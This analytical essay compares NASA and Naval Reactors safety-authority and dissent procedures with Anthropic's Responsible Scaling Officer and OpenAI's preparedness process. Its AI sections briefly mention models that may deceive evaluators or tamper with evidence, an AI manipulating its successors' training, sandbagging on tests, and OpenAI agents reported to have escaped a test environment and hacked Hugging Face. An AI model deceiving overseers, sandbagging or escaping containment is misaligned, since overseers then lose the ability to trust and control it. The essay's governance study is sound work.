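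The dissent goes to the next level of management, and the level above that must know about it. If the technical authority and the project disagree, both lines of management take the dissent up together, one level at a time, until someone resolves it. A centre director who thinks the matter urgent can ask for a faster hearing. Management must put its decision in writing, give it to the engineer and keep it in the project's records. An official who overrules her must also explain why to her and to his own superiors. If she is still not satisfied, she can appeal again, as far as the Administrator.

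NASA prefers to settle a dissent before the project continues, but the project manager may "proceed at risk" if he thinks this is best for the project and informs the next level up in both lines. That is reasonable for the valve, because the worst result is some wasted work if the engineer wins, but it would make an appeal against a launch worthless. The separate rule on concurrence should prevent this for safety risks. Even so, anyone writing rules for a new authority should state explicitly that an irreversible step must wait for the decision. They should also set a deadline, since NASA asks only for a "timely" decision.

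NASA's handbook requires a clear and sound rationale, "not on vague or unyielding opposition". This keeps out cranks, but a strict manager could use it to bring back the burden of proof that defeated Columbia's engineers. A missing test should count as a sufficient reason to dissent. (The handbook's printed expiry date was January 2025, so anyone copying it should look for a newer edition.)

### How much a direct channel adds

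Suppose four managers stand between an engineer and the person who decides, and each passes on a serious warning 70 per cent of the time. If they act independently, the warning reaches that person with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 per cent, even though none of the four is especially bad at the job.

If the engineer also had a direct channel to the top, and it worked for half of the 76 per cent of warnings that the chain loses, 62 per cent of all warnings would arrive. Without the channel, each of the four managers would have to pass on about 89 per cent of the warnings they receive to match this. Removing two of the managers instead would raise the share of warnings that arrive to only 49 per cent.

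The direct channel will often be more likely to fail in the cases where the chain has failed, but these sums assume it is not. An engineer who says nothing to her branch head because the launch is two weeks away may be just as unwilling to write to the head of the agency. If that pressure means the direct channel works in only a quarter of the cases where the chain fails, it recovers only 19 percentage points, and 43 per cent of warnings arrive.

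The 70 per cent is an invented figure, and real managers do not act independently, because a well-documented warning is more likely to get past all of them than a vague one. The comparison is still useful for designing a direct channel. An e-mail address that anyone can use in an emergency works only if someone has the courage to use it then. Naval Reactors' resident representatives wrote to their director on a fixed schedule, so telling him about a problem required no special step. A channel also works better if the person who receives the reports does not control the engineer's pay or share her manager's deadline.

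### Who pays for the delay

A decision-maker who receives an unfiltered warning can still have good personal reasons to ignore it. Suppose a delay costs $50 million, a failure costs $5 billion, and the delay would remove the danger. The organisation should stop if the chance of failure is above 1 per cent, because the expected cost of failure is then more than $50 million.

The programme manager bears the whole cost of the delay, because it comes out of her budget and she misses her date. But suppose only a tenth of the loss from a failure would fall on her, and the rest on the crew, the agency and the taxpayer. She then counts the failure as a $500 million loss, and stops only if the chance of it is above 10 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, the organisation's expected loss is $250 million, five times the cost of waiting. Her share is $25 million, half the cost of waiting, so she goes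 ahead, even if she is honest and competent.

If the delay would remove only half the danger, the thresholds double to 2 and 20 per cent. The gap between them remains, because it comes from how the costs are divided. Better risk estimates would not close it, and a more careful manager would close it only if she set her own interests aside.

A safety authority can have the opposite bias. If it bore none of the consequences of delay and took all the blame for failure, its best choice would be to stop every launch. Even if it bore a tenth of the consequences of delay, it would stop any launch with a risk of failure above 0.1 per cent, well below the level at which stopping would make sense for the organisation. Disputes over whether to launch should therefore go to someone accountable for both the delay and the loss.

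### STS-121: a warning heard and overruled

A safety objection can reach the head of an agency unfiltered and still be overruled, as happened with STS-121, the second shuttle flight after Columbia. At the readiness review in June 2006, the main dispute was about the ice/frost ramps, pieces of foam covering brackets on the outside of the fuel tank. Engineers feared that a ramp could shed a piece large enough to damage the orbiter. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned the ramps. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, heard the arguments himself and chose to fly.

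Griffin reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if the orbiter was damaged. NASA also had to finish the station before the shuttles retired in 2010, and he thought waiting would put more pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not fight the decision further, because they agreed that the foam threatened the orbiter more than the crew. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July.

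Everyone who needed the evidence had seen it. O'Connor had deferred to shuttle managers over the pictures of Columbia's wing, but this time he said no in front of his superiors. Griffin would also have had to answer for a lost orbiter, so his threshold was probably closer to the agency's than the programme manager's was. But he was responsible for the 2010 deadline too, and the two men had nobody above him at NASA to appeal to. As in the later dispute over Discovery's wing panels, the safe landing doesn't show who was right.

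### Starliner: the right decision after a bad argument

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward to dock. Four recovered, but NASA had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner or wait for a SpaceX capsule.

Engineers from NASA and Boeing fired the thrusters in orbit, tested others on the ground, and found that a Teflon part swelled when hot and blocked the propellant. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), they could not tell how much the thrusters could do on the way home before the swelling caused trouble. On 2 August Boeing declared its confidence in the capsule. On 24 August NASA's leaders decided, unanimously by their account, to bring it back without its crew. Wilmore and Williams returned in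 March 2025, after more than eight months in space on a test flight planned for about eight days.

On that evidence the system worked, because NASA kept the crew off the capsule when it did not know how dangerous the thrusters were. NASA's later investigation, which drew on 66 interviews and was published in February 2026 (NASA, 2026), gives a much worse picture of how the agency reached that decision. A passage reproduced in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) describes managers at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme who kept signalling that they were ready to undock with the crew. The technical authorities felt that these managers undervalued or ignored their input. One interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother?" A "governance intervention", as the report calls it, was needed to get more data analysed before the final decision.

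*We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) reports that some staff also felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The burden of proof had reversed, as it had with Columbia 21 years earlier. Some interviewees attributed this to managers who had learned their jobs on the shuttle, when accepting the risk was often the only way to get a crew home. This time, the station and a second capsule gave NASA an alternative.

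No formal dissent settled the argument. About ten days before the decision, reporters asked about rumours that staff had filed dissents, and officials replied that NASA had not yet reached a position to dissent from. This fits the procedure Hyde and colleagues describe, under which anyone can dissent once somebody has made a decision. Staff therefore had no formal remedy during the weeks when managers were pressing their case. The mission managers published no agenda for their meetings, so people felt they had to attend every one in case it was the one that mattered. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel later argued that the agency should have declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after docking. Panel member Charlie Precourt said this would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide.

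The programme's managers had a strong interest in the answer, because NASA wanted two companies able to fly crews and witnesses told the investigators that the managers could succeed only if Starliner flew. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator since December 2025, as writing that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds". Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) reports that he also blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". Such conditions can make a manager less willing to stop than the agency would want.

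Accounts of the meetings differ. Steve Stich, who managed the programme, said in September 2024 that they had been tense but not heated. An interviewee told the investigators, "There was yelling in meetings." Memories may have become more fixed during the months when the delayed return was in the news. The people pushing for an outcome may also have noticed the pressure less than the people they were pushing. The chair of a meeting will usually say that people felt free to object, so an assessor who asks only the chair may not learn about the pressure.

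The empty capsule landed safely, but one of its crew module thrusters failed on the way down. Officials said at the time that a backup had prevented any loss of performance. The investigators pointed out that this backup was the only thruster left for that axis, and that losing it would have killed a crew. The failure supports the decision to keep the astronauts off, but partly by luck, because the thruster that failed was of a different design from the ones the engineers had argued about all summer.

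### Artemis II: a hearing after the decision

In 2022, the Artemis I capsule returned from an uncrewed flight around the Moon with chunks missing from its heat shield. NASA concluded that the shield had cracked under pressure because its material was not porous enough to let hot gas escape, as Jatan explains in *Moon Monday #257*. For Artemis II, which would carry a crew, NASA kept a nearly identical shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to manage the heat.

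Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist, objected. He wanted NASA to try the new path on an uncrewed flight first, according to Scientific American. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had also voiced concerns. He served on the independent team that NASA appointed to review the damage and came to believe that the mission was safe to fly, but KQ2 quotes him calling the shield "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts.

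On 8 January 2026 Isaacman brought both men to headquarters to meet the engineers who had investigated the damage, the head of the review team and senior spaceflight officials. The meeting lasted more than three hours, according to an Ars Technica report quoted by Silicon Graybeard (2026). According to the same report, quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis 2 manned despite heat shield questions*, Isaacman began by saying that he accepted the agency's decision to fly and hoped that access to the experts would ease the two men's concerns. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda writes that he had expected a technical discussion but was not going to be allowed to present his own case.

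The meeting was more open than most such reviews, since NASA let in two reporters and showed its analysis to a critic. But it did not meet the requirements for reviewing a dissent, which are a joint statement of the facts and both positions, and a decision-maker who has not yet decided. As an outsider, Camarda also had no right to a written answer under NASA's rules. The head of an organisation who wants credit for hearing critics should meet them while the decision is still open and tell them what evidence would change it.

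Olivas's change of mind deserves some weight because he had the data and had started out as a doubter. NASA's engineers had also studied what would happen if large pieces of the shield came away completely, the case that mattered most to the crew. Neither fact resolves Camarda's complaint that nobody had flown the new path. Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, and its crew returned safely. The condition of the recovered shield is better evidence about his objection than the crew's survival is.

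### Signs of failure

Silence is hard to detect because a meeting in which everyone agrees looks the same as one in which people have given up. NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said during the Starliner debate that he was "hyper-focused" on organisational silence, but the interviews later found plenty of it. One sign is a dispute that continues informally after the official decision. Hyde and colleagues call this "churn", and say it happens most often when a programme has accepted a risk and those who disagree have neither dropped the matter nor filed a dissent. An assessor can check for silence by interviewing working engineers in private and comparing their concerns with the minutes. If several of them name the same danger and it is missing from the minutes, people are holding back.

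NASA forbids retaliation against dissenters, but such a rule catches only overt retaliation. A manager can leave someone out of the next project without recording a reason. Working engineers, who usually know the most about a fault, are the most exposed because projects pay for their time, while technical authorities get their funding and appraisals from outside the projects. To check for retaliation, an assessor could compare dissenters' posts and promotions two or three years later with those of similar colleagues. Other signs are many anonymous reports but very few signed ones, and dissenters who are all close to retirement or have already left.

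An authority can also raise too many alarms, so that managers stop reading them and treat a real one as another interruption. But an authority isn't necessarily raising too many alarms just because most of its objections turn out to be wrong. In the example above, the organisation should stop any mission with more than a 1 per cent chance of failure. About 99 of every 100 missions stopped at that threshold would have flown safely. It is better to judge an objection by whether it identifies something that a repair or a test could settle. The authority has a problem if most objections turn out to be unsupported when someone asks for the reasoning, or if people try to slow a project down by threatening dissents that they never file.

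A veto that nobody uses is harder to interpret. Orders to stop work were rare at Naval Reactors, and its staff took this as a sign that sites were stopping unsafe work themselves. Rare use could equally mean that the person who holds the veto is afraid to use it or was chosen for being agreeable. NASA's rules leave some room for choosing someone agreeable, because a project manager must agree to the appointment of the engineering technical authority who will oversee the project. The authority's records should help distinguish these cases. If the authority is working, they will show applications that the programme withdrew or changed after hard questions, and approvals with conditions. A long run of approvals on the original terms suggests that the authority approves applications without real scrutiny, especially if faults later turn up in what it approved.

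### Whether a veto is worth having if a superior can overrule it

A sceptic would say that a veto is only a more formal kind of advice if the head of the organisation can overrule it. Griffin went ahead with a launch after both of his most senior technical advisers recommended against it.

The veto still changes the decision in three ways. It moves the decision from a manager who bears most of the delay and little of the loss to someone with a wider view of both. It makes waiting the default while that person decides. It also means that a named official who overrules a specific warning will have to explain this after an accident. A manager who expects all this will often prefer to run the test. The benefit of changing the decision-maker depends on the superior. One who bore the whole delay and a fifth of the loss would stop only when the risk of an accident exceeded 5 per cent, which is better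 than the manager's threshold of 10 per cent but still well above the organisation's 1 per cent.

A veto that nobody could overrule would be dangerous because it would leave the decision to the party that loses least from delay. It would also give the programme a strong incentive to focus on influencing who gets the job, since a compliant holder would help it more than any argument could.

A power to stop work that superiors can overrule needs a few rules to be worth having. Irreversible work waits until the appeal is over. The superior who hears the appeal must not be running the programme, and must overrule in person and in writing. A copy of the reasons goes to someone outside the chain of command who took no part in the decision, such as a board or an independent panel. That outsider should also track how many refusals are upheld, because if superiors overrule every refusal the technical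 authority is only advising them, and if they uphold every one it may be refusing only when it is sure to win. The outsider matters most where the head of the organisation is also the strongest advocate of the launch date, because the final appeal then goes to someone with the same reasons to press on as the programme manager.

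## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer compared with the model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, makes one member of staff responsible for carrying out its policy on catastrophic risk. This person, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), is probably the closest thing the company has to a technical authority. The NASA and Navy cases suggest six questions for judging how close:

1. What does the office decide? Before the loss of Columbia, NASA's shuttle programme waived its own safety requirements.
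2. To whom does it answer? The director of Naval Reactors can go straight to the Secretary of the Navy.
3. Who pays and staffs it? The shuttle programme bought its own safety services, so its budget limited the checking.
4. Does it see the raw evidence? Columbia's mission managers heard only a spoken summary.
5. Can it stop work? NESC advised replacing Discovery's suspect wing panels, and NASA launched anyway.
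6. Who can overrule it, and does anyone record that? A NASA engineer who files a formal dissent is entitled to a written decision.

Most of the answers come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was the fifth in less than five months, so a newer version may have changed the details.

### What the officer decides

The RSO approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy a model, using the company's risk assessments. He proposes changes to the policy, interprets its wording, oversees how staff carry it out and handles reports of violations. He also checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy, which is useful because a promise to a customer can set a launch date before anyone has assessed the model.

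The policy describes the RSO's approval in detail only for the Risk Report, an account of the dangers of its models that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues criticise. The report and the criticism go to the CEO and the RSO, who together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it.

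NASA held a readiness review before every shuttle launch, but Anthropic can start using a new model between Risk Reports. If it releases a significantly more capable model to the public, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. If it uses a model only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of concluding that the risks are significantly greater than those it has already analysed. The next Risk Report must consider whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable.

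The RSO presumably approves such a decision in advance under his general duty, but the policy does not describe that step or define which decisions are relevant. This gap matters because internal use can itself be dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of an AI system, widely used inside an AI company, that manipulates the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety.

### What version 3.0 did to the rule

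Until February 2026 the RSO had a firm rule to enforce, Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and a more demanding one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally. It puts its detailed goals for improving safety in a separate roadmap and does not treat them as hard commitments.

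Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do leading safety research. This is a serious argument when competitors are close behind, but a company could use it to justify almost any release as long as one rival was careless.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports an October 2026 dispute in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the change among his reasons for doubting the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, answered with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

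The change removed much of what a technical authority would normally enforce. Under the old rule, the Responsible Scaling Officer could point to a missing safeguard and refuse. Now the company has to explain in its Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the CEO wants to go ahead and the officer doesn't, both can be following the policy, which has no requirement that settles who is right.

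Some duties to delay remain in an appendix. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match their level of safety. Both duties depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it often will not know.

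The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. A technical authority should control its own requirements, but here the CEO, who answers for the company's products, helps write them. Anthropic redefined the threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. The July version excludes the case where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress steady.

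Anthropic publishes each change with its reasons, though the rewording might recall the shuttle programme's repeated changes to its debris rule. It also did not use the new wording to avoid the threshold for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold, according to a document published with the model.

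The duty to delay can apply to a model that Anthropic will soon develop, while the policy's mandatory outside review applies only to a report on a model that has already crossed the threshold. The RSO is responsible for interpreting what the November announcement requires.

### Who appoints and pays the officer

The policy describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff". It does not specify who appoints him, who can dismiss him, how long he serves or to whom he reports. By comparison, the director of Naval Reactors has an eight-year term and a job that Congress defined in law.

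The policy gives the RSO no budget of his own, though he has a say in spending because he oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". It also does not require the Anthropic experts who assess the risks to report to him, so research managers may control their pay and computing time.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in 2024. The current policy does not name the RSO, so it is not certain that he still holds the post. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* described him as chief science officer in October 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy lists the RSO among those who must approve big advances, but Mowshowitz's analysis of it lists the "CSO" instead. This suggests that Kaplan held both posts in the spring of 2026, though the evidence is indirect. SUBSAFE's warrants name the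 responsible engineer, and an AI company could easily publish its officer's name too.

### What the officer sees

Anthropic does better on access to evidence. A Risk Report must include test results on each model's abilities and behaviour, and describe the safeguards and how well they work. The RSO receives both the report and the colleagues' criticism. If he is also chief science officer, he can probably see any test result he asks for and judge whether the test was good.

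Anthropic also shares the complete report with at least 200 employees. Someone who ran a test can therefore check whether a warning from it is missing from the report. Before July 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to share the complete report with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It said it narrowed access because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive.

AI evaluation also has a problem that NASA did not face. Anthropic warns in the policy that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to deceive people or tamper with evidence. The RSO could then read every original result and still get a false picture. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence in that situation, but the policy does not give the RSO a team that could repeat the most important tests without help from the systems under suspicion.

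### If the CEO and the officer disagree

The policy seems to require approval from both the CEO and the RSO, which would make the RSO's approval a concurrence. But it has no rule for a disagreement between them. It does not name anyone to settle the dispute, require the company to keep a model out of use in the meantime, or entitle the RSO to take his case to the board on his own.

An RSO who reports to the CEO could end up just agreeing with his boss on decisions they are supposed to make jointly. If neither gave way, the dispute would probably reach the board, which can replace the CEO. But the RSO would have to rely on his own standing to bring it to the board, and a less prominent successor might not try.

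The policy doesn't require a record of such a dispute either. The CEO and RSO inform the board after they approve a Risk Report, so what the board receives need not mention a disagreement they settled beforehand. If the CEO talked the RSO out of an objection in March and the model caused harm in June, an investigator might find that both had signed but find no record of the objection.

### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

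Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. To protect this purpose, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public.

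According to the filing, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

For most Risk Reports, the board and the trust learn of the decision after the CEO and RSO have made it. But the board and the trust must approve the report in advance if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies' models already create. Wider approval is sensible in this case because a company in a race will find that argument very tempting.

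The weakness is that the policy doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk plays a major role, and therefore whether the rule applies. The CEO and RSO control the report that makes the argument, and if they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need the board's approval. NASA had a similar problem when it recorded a foam loss as an "action," which kept the loss out of Columbia's readiness review.

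The trust became a stronger check in April 2026, when version 3.2 allowed it to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. These reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with almost nothing removed. Anthropic must arrange a review without being asked if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to judge the report. Any one of the RSO, the CEO, the board or the trust can declare that too much is missing, so one executive cannot prevent a review by insisting that the public version is good enough.

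Outside reviewers' comments, however, usually come after the CEO and RSO have made their decision. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy. This review does not assess whether the decisions were right, and it includes nothing like SUBSAFE's inspections of individual submarines. An auditor who checked only procedures could confirm that the CEO and RSO had approved a report without noticing that a crucial test was worthless.

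Even so, checks on procedure can find real problems. Anthropic (2026) still publishes the results of its own review of the policy's first year. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The second fault is more serious because it can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be right, but the company itself assessed the consequences of missing its requirement and then relaxed it. An independent authority would have handled at least those two steps.

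### Reporting a violation

Employees who think the company has broken its policy can raise this, anonymously or by name, with the RSO or with at least one executive who does not report to him. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Anthropic must investigate each report promptly, correct any violation and document what it found. It promises to protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board receives an update every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and hears promptly about any confirmed violation involving a serious safety risk. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

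In March 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its separate policy on such reports, which it had introduced internally in February. The new version added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally is easier than making a formal complaint, so problems may surface earlier.

These rules deal well with a bad RSO but less well with a determined CEO. An executive who doesn't report to the RSO may still report to the CEO, who makes the main decisions with the RSO. The scaling policy has no equivalent rule sending complaints about the CEO to the board.

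A bigger limitation is that the process covers violations but not technical disagreements. Suppose an evaluator thinks her team stopped testing too early to rule out that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the company followed its procedures, she has no violation to report. Version 3.0 made this more likely because the main question is now whether an argument is strong enough, and people can disagree about that without anyone breaking a rule.

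She can still put her objection in the internal feedback on the Risk Report, which goes to the CEO and RSO and then to the board and the trust. A warning could reach them this way with very little filtering. But the policy does not require anyone to answer her, pass on her exact words or wait until someone has dealt with the objection, so she has no equivalent of NASA's formal dissent.

### The delays of November 2026

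On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws to slow the development of advanced AI and described steps Anthropic had already taken. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The stated reason, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), was that the classifiers that detect misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic had also restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while it did more tests and strengthened its monitoring.

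Anthropic separately delayed its next model, moving early training from November to January. Johnson treats the six weeks as a delay to a release, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

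These were substantial steps for a company that had first sold shares to the public on 19 November. The paused release also resembles what a technical authority does, since someone compared a safeguard with a standard, found that it fell short and held back the product. But neither Scripps News nor Johnson mentions the RSO. Both attribute the decisions to Amodei or the company, and Amodei presents the measures as voluntary steps towards the laws he wants, not as requirements of the scaling policy.

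The RSO may have played a large part behind the scenes, or a small one. Either way, the episode shows that Anthropic's CEO was willing to accept a delay, but not that anyone could have imposed one on him. NASA was in a similar position in 2005, when its Administrator personally insisted on treating ice on the shuttle's tank as a danger. He was right, but the next Administrator might not have noticed the danger.

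Amodei said that he could extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He did not say how progress would be measured or who would have to be satisfied, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could keep the delay in place if Amodei wanted to end it. Better evidence of the RSO's power would be a release that the CEO wanted and the RSO refused, with a record of how they resolved the disagreement.

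### Whether a senior insider should hold the post

The main argument for someone like Kaplan is that he understands the work. He helped develop constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models to follow written principles, so his staff would find it hard to mislead him about a test. He also hears about new models long before an outsider would, while they are still easy to change.

Kaplan is also a co-founder, which makes him harder for a CEO to ignore than a middle manager. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists him among the seven members of the company that holds the founders' controlling vote. If he refused to approve a model, Amodei would have to take the refusal seriously, whatever the policy said about disagreements. NASA's safety staff had more formal independence from the shuttle programme, yet Bryan O'Connor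 deferred to its managers over the pictures of Columbia's wing.

However, a chief science officer who is also RSO has to judge research in which he has a stake. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic plans to use AI to improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. The policy's threshold for automated research covers the same activity. A chief science officer would normally want that research to succeed, but as RSO he also has to help decide when it has become too dangerous. He also has less time for safety than someone whose only job is RSO.

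Kaplan's shareholding is another source of conflict. Mint puts it at 242.4 million shares, so a one-dollar fall in the share price would cost him $242.4 million on paper. Owning shares gives him a reason to avoid an accident that would ruin the company, but not to take into account the full harm to everyone else.

Suppose a delay would cost Anthropic 1 per cent of its value, or $13 billion at the $1.3 trillion valuation that Scripps News reported in November. Suppose it would also prevent an accident that would destroy the company and do $13 trillion of damage to other people. These figures are invented, apart from the valuation. Shareholders would gain from the delay only if the chance of the accident was above 1 per cent, but society as a whole would gain if it was above about 0.1 per cent. The size of Kaplan's holding doesn't change the 1 per cent threshold, because it affects his losses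 from the delay and the accident in the same proportion. The gap is realistic in one respect, since International Business Times reports that Anthropic warned investors of damages too large to insure.

Kaplan may well care more about the public than about his shares, and nothing in the published record shows that he has approved something he thought unsafe. But the next RSO could have the same incentives and care less about the public, so the office should not depend on the holder's character.

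Naval Reactors offers only partial support for this arrangement. It also combines design and safety under one director, but it is independent of the people who want the ship at sea, while an RSO who is also a founder and an executive belongs to the organisation that has an interest in releasing the model. His expertise is a good reason to require his advice on every important decision, but a much weaker reason to make his the only signature besides the CEO's.

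## OpenAI's preparedness head and safety committees compared with the model

At OpenAI, a head of preparedness and two committees share the work that Anthropic gives largely to its Responsible Scaling Officer. The head of preparedness, an employee, leads the assessment of severe risks from the company's models. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews those assessments and recommends what to do. The Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and can delay a release. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates, rather than any of these three, normally decides whether to release a model.

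### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

The procedure comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that crosses a "High" threshold in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that crosses a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November.

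Suppose OpenAI has trained a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Staff first run automated tests, for which they chose warning scores in advance. They send the advisory group a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that might affect how to interpret them. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to draw out dangerous abilities.

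If the model has crossed the High threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. Altman or his designee accepts or rejects the recommendation and takes responsibility for the remaining risk. The board's committee can review that decision and demand information about it.

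OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, adds a requirement that OpenAI record in writing why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. After an accident, an investigator could check whether any of those conditions had arisen and whether anyone had noticed. The document assigns legal responsibility to two companies, one for the United States and one for Europe. Rickover believed that only an individual could be responsible, so he would probably have wanted it to name a person.

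The newest account of the process is OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by OpenAI's staff, and again before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both changes help put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

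The earlier review matters because a committee that could only block releases could not have blocked the worst known failure, which did not involve a release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The post is vague about who conducts these reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered release, so the looser wording may apply only to earlier stages. Someone building a similar process should specify who can fail a model at each stage, because a required review is a weak safeguard if the team that wants to proceed can conduct it.

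### An advisory group without a veto

The framework is unusually explicit about the advisory group's limits. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". Altman can go ahead even if the group objects or has not finished its review. The group can therefore only advise, which is weaker than the power to withhold agreement that Anthropic's policy seems to give its Responsible Scaling Officer.

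Altman or his designee also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and the chair makes any final decision for the group. OpenAI says the short terms bring in fresh views, but they also mean that a member who opposes a popular launch may be gone before the next one. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This gives the safety reviewers some responsibility for the schedule, which the Columbia board wanted them not to have.

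The group does control some classifications. It approves the descriptions of how each danger could arise, and it decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. This would make it harder for a launch team at OpenAI to reclassify a danger the way the shuttle's managers reclassified the foam. How much harder depends on who sits on the group. The framework describes the members only as leaders from across the company, so some of them may be responsible for products.

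The rules on evidence are better than those the Columbia engineers faced. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better methods may later draw out more of its abilities. It says in the Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. The Preparedness Framework accounts for "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use, and calls for better tests or a cautious estimate of the model's true ability.

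How well these rules work depends on the reports that reach the group. When a model stays below the warning scores in the automated tests, the group may recommend no further action, so a badly designed test could end the inquiry early. The Capabilities Report also includes only the observations its writers consider worth mentioning. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework does not require it to record a minority opinion, whereas at Naval Reactors an objector's own words went to the director.

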